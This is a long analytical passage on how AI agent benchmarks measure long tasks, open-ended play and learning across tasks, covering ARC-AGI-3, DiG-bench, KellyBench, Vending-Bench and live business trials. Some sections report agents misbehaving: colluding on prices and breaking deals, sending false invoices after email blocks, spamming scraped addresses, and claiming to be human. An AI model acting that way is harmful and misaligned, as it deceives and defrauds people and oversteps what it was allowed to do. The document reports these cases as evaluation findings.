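Step count alone can explain why agents that are good at single jobs rarely finish long projects. The compounding formula explains the gap in ViBench 2.0, the lack of completed projects in HandsOffBench and most of the gap among the stronger agents in EvoCode-Bench. It can't explain why agents do worse on the same subtask or bug when it is part of a chain. Dependence on earlier work is the best explanation for that decline, which in ChainSWE is large enough to matter in practice.

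These studies don't support a general division, such as half for the number of steps and half for dependence. The balance changes with the task and the agent, and it also depends on the score, since an all-or-nothing score makes the number of steps matter more. Each design also leaves some causes mixed together:

| Study | Comparison | Causes still mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Shorter and longer tasks | Number of steps, their difficulty, dependence |
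| Wang and Li | Scenes with and without disturbances | Keeping track of changes, extra actions |
| Chua | Subtasks alone and inside projects | Faulty earlier work, long history, remaining budget |
| Shen and colleagues | Rounds from correct code and from the agent's own | Compounding, quality of earlier code, session history |
| ChainSWE | Bugs after correct fixes and after the agent's own | Unfixed bugs, hidden flaws in working fixes |

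A correct starting state can also give the agent extra help. The researchers' code may be better organised than the agent's, or may show how they expect the agent to solve the next problem. Giving an agent one stage at a time also tells it how to divide up the work, which it would otherwise have to decide for itself. A lower score on the full task could then come from poor planning, even if the agent's earlier work is sound.

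The effect of a long history is especially hard to isolate when each task builds on the last, because the context window and the files change together. *No Reset* (2026) proposes running independent tasks one after another in the same session and comparing each result with the same task run alone. A drop in performance would then come from what the agent carries over, not from errors in earlier work that the next task depends on. The opposite experiment would clear the history but keep the agent's files.

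Without a controlled experiment, what looks like a cause of failure may only be a symptom. In SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks described by Peng and colleagues, none of the 71 runs in which the harness compacted the history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of runs without compaction. The summaries may have left out something important, or struggling agents may have produced more text and so reached the context limit more often.

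Researchers also need to distinguish between the ways subtasks depend on each other. *HospitalBench* (2026) tests simulated robots on ten hospital chores, each a chain of five subtasks, and labels the type of dependence at every link. If a robot parks a trolley a few centimetres off its mark, it has to adjust every later grasp. If it sees a card naming the right forceps, it must remember the name after the card has gone. Both chains have the same number of subtasks, but better memory would help only with the second.

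## Simulations, games and live trials where the agent chooses what to do

In most of the experiments on task length, researchers set the agent's task, so they could change one condition and compare scores. Games without instructions, simulated markets and real businesses leave more decisions to the agent. They resemble much ordinary work more closely, but a good result may come from good choices, a helpful harness or luck, and it takes some effort to tell which.

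### ARC-AGI-3: finding the rules and the goal

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. In the original tests, the model was told only that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The agent has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning by trying moves and watching the grid change.

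The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and random play occasionally passes it. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so an agent that passed one level by accident is likely to struggle with the next. The agent has to discover more than in KellyBench, where the objective is a formula, but every game has a fixed win condition, which leaves the agent less to decide. ARC Prize describes the mechanics and goals as "closed-ended".

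The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio so that brute-force search earns almost nothing. (As printed, the formula allows a level score of 132%, although the text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum as 115%.)

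A game's score is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. Unfinished levels score zero, and a cap stops very fast play on early levels from making up for them. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

This score combines how many levels an agent completes with how few actions it uses. In a five-level game, an agent that completes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the human number of actions on the first three levels but never completes the fourth scores 40%.

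A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above ordinary human performance. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it considered only games that at least two of ten members of the public had finished. The human baseline h is a median that leaves out everyone who gave up on the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

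### From under 1% to 100%

Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard in March 2026 with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, so they reviewed its attempts to find out what was going wrong.

OpenAI's researchers blamed two features of the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

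OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, considers general-purpose settings legitimate if they are open to all users and testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both the standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and the "Provider Adapter", which also keeps its reasoning.

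| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had put that standard score at 79% in November. The other score for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't list the harness. The table's entries for the other three models match their adapter scores, so the Fable 5.2 entry is almost certainly an adapter score too.

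Changing the harness reverses the order of the two leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and slightly behind it with the adapter. Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large improvement.

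With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra's score hardly depended on how much it reasoned. It got 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", and all six settings were within about three points of one another. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and "low" did worse than "none". ARC Prize lists one score for each setting, at a cost of between $17,000 and $50,000 each, so it's hard to say whether "low" did worse by chance.

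ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it gives every model the same interface, and that a truly general system should manage with the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its own products keep it available. Both arguments are reasonable, but they address different questions. The standard harness partly tests how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning. The adapter scores settle the narrower question of whether agents can work out unfamiliar rules and goals, at least in small deterministic games.

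GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. In one game with extending and retracting mechanisms, it wrote its plan as an ordered list of lengths to change, in a shorthand it had made up. At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The foundation is stricter about harnesses that developers build for the benchmark itself. In its early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so a strategy that works for one game may not help with the next. Such systems compete in a separate contest. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the contest's ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%.

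*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an open-weight model on a single graphics card, without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about the rules in short batches of moves, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices, none decisive on its own. This makes it hard to tell how much the model itself contributed to the score.

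### Hidden rules without the grid

Some of the early difficulty may have come from reading a large grid rather than from learning the rules. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. It took 29 steps per level on average, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost the same (24 and 23).

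Several things besides the grid differ between this result and Gemini's far lower 0.40% at launch. The launch score came from private games, which are harder than the public ones. The text versions could not copy the originals exactly, because some puzzles are spatial by nature. The researchers also counted a game as beaten if any of Gemini's runs won it. Most importantly, their harness preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and OpenAI had tripled its score by changing how memory was handled, without changing the grids. Perception was probably part of the early problem, but this comparison can't show how large a part.

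DiG-bench consists of 70 other text games, most of them private. The player sees a short string, usually one line, and must discover the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games include a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up steps. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, though some attempts took more than an hour. Claude Opus 5 beat 50 of the 70, and the weakest model beat one.

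In the most informative experiment, Battleday and colleagues reran Gemini 3.1 Pro with a short description of each game's rules and win condition, but no advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, up from 18 without the description. Because the games, model and harness stayed the same, this isolates the effect of hidden rules far better than a comparison between two benchmarks could. Most combinations of model and game had only one run, but a difference of 51 games is much too large to be due to chance.

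More elaborate harnesses didn't help on the 20 hardest games. Prime Agent, which had recently scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did no better than the basic harness when both used Opus 5. The harness made an enormous difference on ARC-AGI-3, but DiG-bench's basic harness already included the most valuable improvement, which was keeping the model's reasoning and, in most runs, its full history.

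The two benchmarks also score exploration differently. On ARC-AGI-3, each action an agent uses to test an idea lowers its score unless the test saves more actions later. DiG-bench doesn't penalise exploration within the step limit, because its designers want to see agents set up informative situations that don't lead directly to the goal. A cautious player who tests every assumption could therefore do well on DiG-bench and badly on ARC-AGI-3.

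BALROG's games are older, and its 2024 scores are mostly of historical interest because they come from models several generations old. GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten the first stages of Baba Is You, the commercial game that BALROG's Baba Is AI is based on, but it used another harness, so the result isn't a BALROG score. Battleday and colleagues object that such games come with many of their rules explained and mix discovery with vision, navigation and planning beyond a single context window. A failure in NetHack could come from any of these. NetHack also generates a new dungeon for each game, so one run is weak evidence of an agent's skill.

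### Betting skill and betting luck

In KellyBench, the agent chooses its own betting strategy. Grady and colleagues ran each model five times through the same football season. The best average return was −8%, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

Because the reward is logarithmic, losing half the money (log ½ ≈ −0.69) exactly cancels doubling it (log 2 ≈ 0.69). This punishes oversized bets, even good ones. Suppose an agent has a 55% chance of winning a bet that pays even money. If it stakes 10% of its bankroll, the expected reward is

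0.55 × log 1.1 + 0.45 × log 0.9 ≈ 0.005.

If the agent stakes 30%, the expected reward is about −0.016, and its bankroll will tend to shrink over time even though every bet is in its favour. The best stake in this example is 10%. The rule for finding it is called the Kelly criterion, hence the benchmark's name.

Even with the right stake, an agent making 100 bets like this one would lose money overall about 31% of the time through bad luck, so a loss over one season is weak evidence of a bad strategy. Repeating the run doesn't fully solve the problem, because the match results are the same every time. A sensible strategy that was unlucky that season would do badly in all five runs.

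The expert marking scheme matters here because it grades the strategy regardless of what the bets returned. Claude Opus 4.6's low marks and losses together are much better evidence of poor play than the losses alone. But the marks measure agreement with people who have worked at betting funds, so a good strategy they hadn't thought of would score badly.

An agent that staked a penny on each matchday would have finished the season with almost all of its money, beating every model's average. An agent with no advantage over the bookmaker should bet as little as it can, so this isn't a flaw in the scoring. The models' usual mistake was to keep betting substantial sums without an advantage. GPT-5.4 avoided this mistake in its run of penny bets.

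### Money as a score in Vending-Bench 2

Vending-Bench 2 scores models by their final balance, which is easy to understand and has no upper limit, so the benchmark can keep ranking them as they improve.

However, one very profitable run can dominate the average of five. An agent that ends four runs with $2,000 and one with $20,000 averages $5,600, which puts it ahead of an agent that ends every run with $5,000. Someone looking for a reliable shopkeeper would prefer the second agent, so the individual balances are worth publishing beside the average.

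Balances can also be compared only within one version of the simulation. Andon Labs has retired the original Vending-Bench and also tests agents in competition with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, but this can't be compared with a single-player score because each agent's sales depended on its rivals' prices.

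In the same test, the agents began coordinating their prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A ranking by final balance would not show this illegal price-fixing, which a shop owner would want to know about.

### Businesses with real customers

Project Vend used real customers rather than simulated ones, which follow rules that the designers wrote. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a modified version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where employees bought the goods. Anthropic reported that the agent lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Mischievous employees also persuaded it to sell them items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

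The shop later improved. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. This is his opinion, and his company runs such businesses. Testing it would require a human shopkeeper with the same customers. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because the project's second phase introduced a newer model and other changes at the same time.

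By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents made all the business decisions, but Andon Labs staff could restock the machines and help with orders for a fee. The trials therefore tested an agent's judgement about stock and prices more than its ability to run a shop alone.

Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Andon Labs gave a Gemini-based agent $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, where human staff made and served the food. The agent obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, bought tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days forgot to order bread in time. About a month after opening, the café had taken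 in $5,700 and spent over $16,000. Some of the spending was normal start-up costs. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the agent forgot its earlier orders once they fell outside its context window.

One shop or café per model can't separate the model's ability from its circumstances. Andon Labs went some way towards solving this in December 2026 with MMM-Bench, in which three models each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email. The agents chose what to sell, but could not contact strangers to find customers, and nobody was allowed to help them. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the result of each one:

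| Model | Losses of the five businesses | Average loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first by average profit because it spent the least, although it sold nothing. An agent that did nothing would have ranked above it. On KellyBench, an agent without an edge is right to be cautious, but here the task was to build a business, and Claude Fable 5.2's 11 sales look like more progress towards that than an unspent budget.

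The ranking is also uncertain. A single business that printed funeral programmes accounts for half of Fable 5.2's losses. Astra's and Fable 5.2's averages differ by $113, with a standard error of about $88, so chance could easily explain the gap. With businesses this variable, Andon Labs would need about a dozen per model for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. Also, 77 hours is very little time for a new company to find customers, so a person with the same budget and rules might well lose money too.

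Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with looser rules. Seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours. One, based on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, after email providers blocked its messages. Bottleneck Labs says it voided all the invoices immediately. Another agent, based on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 addresses of job seekers and sent them spam.

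These agents lost about $360 in real transactions and used about $2,800 worth of computing, so a profit figure that excluded the cost of the model would miss most of the loss. The trial shows that agents can send false invoices, but with one run per model it can't show that Qwen is more likely than Grok to do so. MMM-Bench's ban on contacting strangers would prevent much of this harm, but would also make it harder for an honest agent to find its first customers.

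PredictionArena avoids some of the trouble of starting a business by having agents trade on existing prediction markets. An agent decides which events to bet on and how much to risk, and the market settles the result without a human judge. The agent can't have seen the outcomes in training, because they haven't happened yet. But nobody can repeat the test. A model released six months later will face different events at different prices, so its profit can't be compared directly with an earlier model's. Agents that trade over the same weeks can be compared, but a few surprising outcomes may still decide their ranking.

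### Small samples, human help and repeatable tests

A May 2026 paper on open-world evaluations makes a general case for live trials. It argues that benchmarks favour tasks that designers can specify precisely, and that much important work can't be specified that way. In the paper's own trial, an agent worked on publishing an iPhone app. That job is easy to name but hard to put into a benchmark, because it ends with a decision by Apple, which researchers don't control.

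The usual objection is that live trials are too small and too dependent on human help to compare models. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, its true success rate could be anywhere above 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Five successes in five attempts raise that lower bound only to about 55%. A small trial can show that an agent is able to do a task, but ranking models requires knowing how often each one succeeds, which takes many more attempts.

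Human help can also distort the results, and more runs won't fix this. If a person enters a security code or answers a supplier's question, the agent may get credit for a job that it could not have finished alone. Researchers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what help they will give and recording each time they give it. Some help, such as opening the bank account, is required only for legal or safety reasons, so needing it is little evidence of what the agent can do. Help with choosing products or prices is much more serious, because the trial is meant to test those choices.

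Simulations are better than live trials for comparing models because every model can start from the same state, as often as the budget allows. Luck and the designers' choices still affect the results, though, and the harness matters in both simulations and live trials. The Stockholm café agent's repeated orders and GPT-5.6 Sol's early troubles on ARC-AGI-3 may have had similar causes, since both lost access to their own history. OpenAI could test this on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the settings, running the same games again and measuring the difference. For the café, the explanation remains a plausible guess because nobody can rerun the trial under the same conditions with a larger context window.

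In a November 2026 essay, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to fit this description. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that its five businesses opened and sold nothing. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the goals itself, but it finds out when it has completed a level, and the rules never change. An agent with a new online shop may wait days without learning whether the product, the price or the advertising is wrong.

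The comparison isn't a clean test of their claim, because the games had a human baseline and the businesses ran for only 77 hours, under rules that blocked an obvious way to find customers. DiG-bench also shows that verifiable tasks can still be hard when the rules are difficult to discover. A better test would keep the business the same and vary how soon and how clearly the agent learns the results of its decisions, which is practical only in a simulation.

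Live trials can supply the material for such simulations. Vending-Bench 2 already builds on lessons from Andon Labs' real vending machines, according to Epoch AI. Researchers could also simulate the Stockholm café with the same suppliers and menu, then run it many times with different context windows, with and without a written record of past orders, to test whether forgetting explains the 3,000 gloves.

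## Why benchmarks that allow learning across tasks are compared separately

An agent that keeps its notes from one task to the next may do better on later tasks than on earlier ones. Its average score then depends on its initial ability, how much it learned and how many tasks it had. If the agent is reset after each task, the average depends only on its initial ability and on chance. The main argument for comparing the two kinds of benchmark separately is that their averages measure different things.

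### What an average score measures

If researchers reset the agent and the environment between tasks, each task is a separate sample of what the agent can do. The average score estimates the agent's chance of success on tasks of that kind. The order of the tasks doesn't matter, and adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates.

In a task stream, the average over n tasks estimates

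(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where pₜ is the chance of success on task t for an agent that has already been through tasks 1 to t − 1. A different order, length or memory system changes these chances, so it changes the quantity that the average estimates.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) shows how much the memory system can matter. Its agents repair code in a stream of tasks from several recurring families, and store skills as they go. Changing only which stored skills an agent could retrieve for a new task determined whether a skill that was useful in its own family raised or lowered the overall score. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models and found that models differ widely in how they use the same combination.

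Models that score about the same with resets can also score differently in a stream. *No Reset* ran the same SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks both ways, with the same graders. With resets, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 50.4%. In streams of up to 40 tasks from one code repository, Opus 4.6 solved 50.2% and DeepSeek solved 44.3%, a gap of about six points.

The average over a stream is still useful. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) treats it as the quantity a learning agent should maximise, which makes sense if the goal is to complete as much of that stream as possible. But the average is a poor guide to how the agent would do on a shorter or longer stream, or on a single task.

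### Two agents that average 58%

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks in the same order, and researchers repeat the test often enough to know each agent's success rate on every task. Agent A succeeds 58% of the time on each task. Agent B starts at 40% and improves by four percentage points with each task, reaching 76% on the tenth, so it also averages 58%.

| | First five tasks | Last five tasks | All ten |
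|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Agent B | 48% | 68% | 58% |

A and B tie only because of the stream's length. A led by ten points after five tasks. If the stream had continued to twenty tasks and B had stayed at 76%, B would have averaged 67%. A is the better choice for someone with a single job, and B is probably better for someone with years of similar work.

A learning curve, which plots the success rate against the position in the stream, separates the two agents at once. But it doesn't show why B improved. B may have learned from experience, or the later tasks may simply have been easier for it. Two more tests can distinguish these explanations:

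| Test of agent B | If B learned | If the later tasks were easier |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | Rises from 40% to 76% | Rises from 40% to 76% |
| Reversed order | Rises from 40% to 76% | Falls from 76% to 40% |
| Original order with resets | Stays at 40% | Rises from 40% to 76% |

The middle column assumes that all ten tasks are equally hard and equally instructive. But an agent may learn little from a hard task if it comes first, so reversing the order can change how much the agent learns. Some streams can't be reversed, for example when a later task uses files from an earlier one. *PATH-Bench* (2026) keeps the test task fixed and varies the tasks before it. It estimates which tasks help or harm performance on which others, then builds sequences in which the earlier tasks mostly help or mostly harm.

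Running agent A with resets is also useful, because a flat curve doesn't prove that the agent learned nothing. If A's success rate with resets falls from 58% to 30% over the ten tasks, the tasks were getting harder and A's experience made up for it. If the rate rises to 80%, the tasks were getting easier and A's experience was hurting its performance.

### Why ten linked tasks carry less information

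Real tests have few runs, so chance matters. If agent A's ten tasks are independent and it attempts each once, the standard error of its average is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 10) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 percentage points. In a stream, the results of one run tend to go together. An agent that works out early on how a company organises its files may do well on everything that follows, while the same agent in another run misses this and struggles throughout. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two tasks in a run, the standard error becomes

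√(0.58 × 0.42 / 10 × (1 + 9ρ)).

With ρ at 0.2, this is about 26 points, as large as the error from only three or four independent tasks.

Researchers can account for links between tasks in a stream by treating the whole stream as one sample. *No Reset* does this for its confidence intervals, so its 420 SWE-Bench Pro tasks count as only 11 samples, one per repository. The intervals were nearly the same with and without resets, at ±3.5 and ±3.4 points for Opus 4.6. The tasks may have been only weakly linked, but this method also tends to give intervals that are too narrow with so few samples.

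Repeating a stream averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other streams. Adding streams from other repositories, companies or users would provide better evidence than repeating the same one more times.

### Gain, plasticity and stability

The most direct measure of learning in a stream is gain. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each agent on the same tasks with and without its accumulated experience. If S is the average score with experience, S₀ the average with resets and S_max the highest possible average, then

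gain = S − S₀

normalised gain = (S − S₀) / (S_max − S₀).

If agent B scores 40% on every task with resets, experience adds 18 of the 60 points it could still gain, a normalised gain of 30%. Physics education researchers use the same formula to measure how much students learn from a course.

Gain shouldn't replace the average score. If agent A also scores 58% with resets, its gain is zero even though it got as much done as B. An agent can also have a large gain mainly because it does badly without its notes. Normalised gain is unstable when the score with resets is near the maximum. For example, an agent that drops from 90% with resets to 80% with experience has a normalised gain of −100%.

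The baseline also has random error. Asawa and colleagues ran the version with experience five times but the baseline, the version with resets, only once. Their standard errors for gain on each task are the same as those for the raw score, so the reported errors leave out the uncertainty in the baseline.

They also divide normalised gain into two parts. Their streams consist of stretches, and the conditions change from one stretch to the next, as when a company reorganises its database. On the first task of a stretch, an agent has only its older experience to rely on. On the rest, it can also use feedback from the new conditions. Let f be the share of tasks that come first in a stretch. Then

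stability = f × (gain on first tasks) / (S_max − S₀)

plasticity = (1 − f) × (gain on other tasks) / (S_max − S₀),

and the two add up to the normalised gain.

Stability is easy to misread because it can be low even when an agent loses nothing as conditions change. Suppose the conditions change halfway through agent B's ten tasks, so that tasks 1 and 6 are the first in their stretches, and B loses nothing at the change. Its gain is 0 on task 1 and 20 points on task 6, an average of 10, while its average gain on the other eight tasks is 20. Its stability is 0.2 × 10/60, or about 3%, and its plasticity is 0.8 × 20/60, or about 27%. Stability makes up only a ninth of B's gain because few tasks come first in a stretch, and one of them is the first of the whole run, when the agent has nothing to remember.

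*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) uses these words differently. It defines plasticity as the improvement on the task the agent is currently learning, and stability as the change in its performance on tasks it learned before.

### Forgetting and generalisation

None of the figures so far would reveal whether agent B could still do the first task after the tenth, because each task comes up only once. To measure forgetting, researchers have to test old tasks again. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), which dates from before language-model agents and concerns the training of neural networks, proposed a grid of scores for this. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after learning task i, with T tasks in total. Then

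backward transfer = [(R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1))] / (T − 1).

Each bracket is the final score on a task minus the score just after learning it. A negative result means forgetting, and a positive one means that later learning improved earlier skills.

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents but compares the final score with the agent's best score on the task. Suppose an agent scores 50% on a task at first, 70% later and 60% at the end. Its backward transfer is +10 points because it finished above its first score, but its forgetting is also 10 points because it finished below its best. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees only one could reach the wrong conclusion.

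Retesting an agent also gives it more experience, which could change how it performs on later tasks in the stream. Researchers can avoid this by saving a copy of the agent's memory after each task and using only that copy for retests.

Generalisation means that experience helps with tasks unlike the ones that provided it. An agent that meets the same bug twice can gain by copying its earlier fix, which shows memory but little else. A simple measure is

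generalisation = success on new tasks after experience − success on the same tasks without it.

*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) follows this design for agents that control a physical or simulated body. The agent completes two basic tasks and then attempts a related but harder one. The researchers compare its success with that of an agent that attempts only the harder task. The benchmark has 100 of these harder tasks.

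Generalisation is close to what the older literature calls forward transfer, but published formulas for forward transfer differ. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malicious code analysis, averages the scores on tasks the model hasn't yet learned without subtracting a baseline, so a model that was good at those tasks from the start also gets a high figure. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) subtracts the score of a separate model trained on one task alone, which is much closer to gain. Backward transfer has the same problem. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which uses images, averages the scores on earlier tasks without subtracting anything, so its figure can be high even when the model has forgotten some of what it learned. Anyone who publishes one of these measures should include the formula.

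*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an immediate improvement on one test isn't enough to claim continual learning. The agent must also retain what it learned over a delay, revise it when the world changes and apply it beyond the cases it remembers. Agent B's rising curve is good evidence of improvement, but by this standard Agent B would need further tests to show continual learning.

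### Adjusting within a task

FutureSim's table is right not to give Gaia2 (Froger et al.) an adaptation mark, even though one of Gaia2's groups of tasks is called Adaptability. In one of these tasks, the user is going to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and wants the agent to update the calendar if she replies to suggest another time or property. The agent has to notice the reply and change its plan, which tests whether it can adjust within a single task. But each scenario has its own starting state, so the agent can't carry what it learns over to the next one.

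Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use "adaptation" far more broadly in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, applying it to any improvement of an agent or its tools after the model's initial training, including further training. They also distinguish short-term memory, which serves the current task, from long-term memory, which lasts across sessions and is necessary for any learning across tasks.

Whether learning counts as "across tasks" depends on what counts as one task. An agent that uses what it learned on one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game to pass the next has learned across tasks if each level is a task, but within a task if the whole game is one. Vending-Bench 2 gives a single score for the whole year, so it has separate tasks only if each day or order is treated as a task.

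In FutureSim, an agent can learn both within a question and across questions during the same run. It can change its forecast of who will lead Nepal after reading new articles, and it can become more cautious about its remaining forecasts after several confident ones turn out wrong. A rising score could reflect either or both kinds of learning, because later forecasts also draw on fresher news.

### Checking the adaptation column

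Goel and colleagues mark a benchmark if an agent can benefit from learning across tasks. They don't specify whether this must be possible under the benchmark's published procedure or whether any way of running it counts. The difference matters for two of the seven marked benchmarks.

BALROG can allow learning across tasks, but its published scores don't reflect any. Paglieri and colleagues tested models zero-shot, meaning without worked examples or practice. Each run was a new, procedurally generated game, so an agent was unlikely to meet the same one twice, though it might still have learned something general. In NetHack, for example, GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food. A note about this could have helped in the next game, but the published tests had no way to carry it forward. People who submit their own agents to BALROG may lengthen the model's history of 16 observations or add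 learning strategies.

The other is *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which took 48 tasks from the release histories of seven Python projects. The agent receives the code as it was before a release, along with the release notes, and must make all the changes the notes describe. A task involves changes to about 21 files on average, so an agent may well learn useful things while it works. But each release is a separate task with its own starting code, and the grader checks only the final result. Le and colleagues deliberately don't split a release into a series of smaller tasks, and mention such a version as "a useful future setting". SWE-EVO therefore doesn't fit the description of a benchmark with persistent sessions, although *No Reset* lists it as one and Goel and colleagues read it similarly.

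The comparison below covers the benchmarks whose procedures are clear enough to check.

| Benchmark | Mark | What the agent can carry forward in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | No | Nothing between scenarios |
| ForecastBench, Prophet Arena | No | Nothing, if each question is a separate run |
| BALROG | Yes | Nothing between games; 16 observations within a game |
| SWE-EVO | Yes | Nothing between releases |
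| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Lessons from earlier levels of the same game |
| KellyBench | Yes | Prediction models and results from earlier matchdays |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Yes | Notes, cash and stock from earlier in the year |
| FutureSim | Yes | Notes and results from earlier questions |

A rule based on published procedures is easier to apply consistently, and under it BALROG and SWE-EVO would lose their marks. A looser reading would let both keep their marks, because somebody could run either one with a lasting memory. But Gaia2 would then need a mark as well, because *No Reset* has run it that way.

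Without SWE-EVO's adaptation mark, no benchmark in the table tests adaptation without being open-ended, and the table doesn't show that such a benchmark can have fairly short runs. *Multi-step SWE* is a better example of this combination.

### A property of the tasks or of the procedure?

The Gaia2 experiments suggest a more basic objection. If researchers can turn almost any benchmark into a stream by leaving out the resets, "tests adaptation" describes how they ran the test rather than its tasks. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) had already rearranged an existing set of coding problems into one sequence per repository. It restores the code before each problem but lets the agent search a record of its earlier attempts and whether they succeeded.

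However, converting a benchmark can take considerable work. In Gaia2, one task may change the contacts or calendar entries that another needs. *No Reset* therefore looked for orders in which completing one task correctly would never make a later one impossible. It found such orders for only 95 of the 160 tasks that involve making changes, and dropped the other 65. It kept all 160 search tasks, which mostly involve reading.

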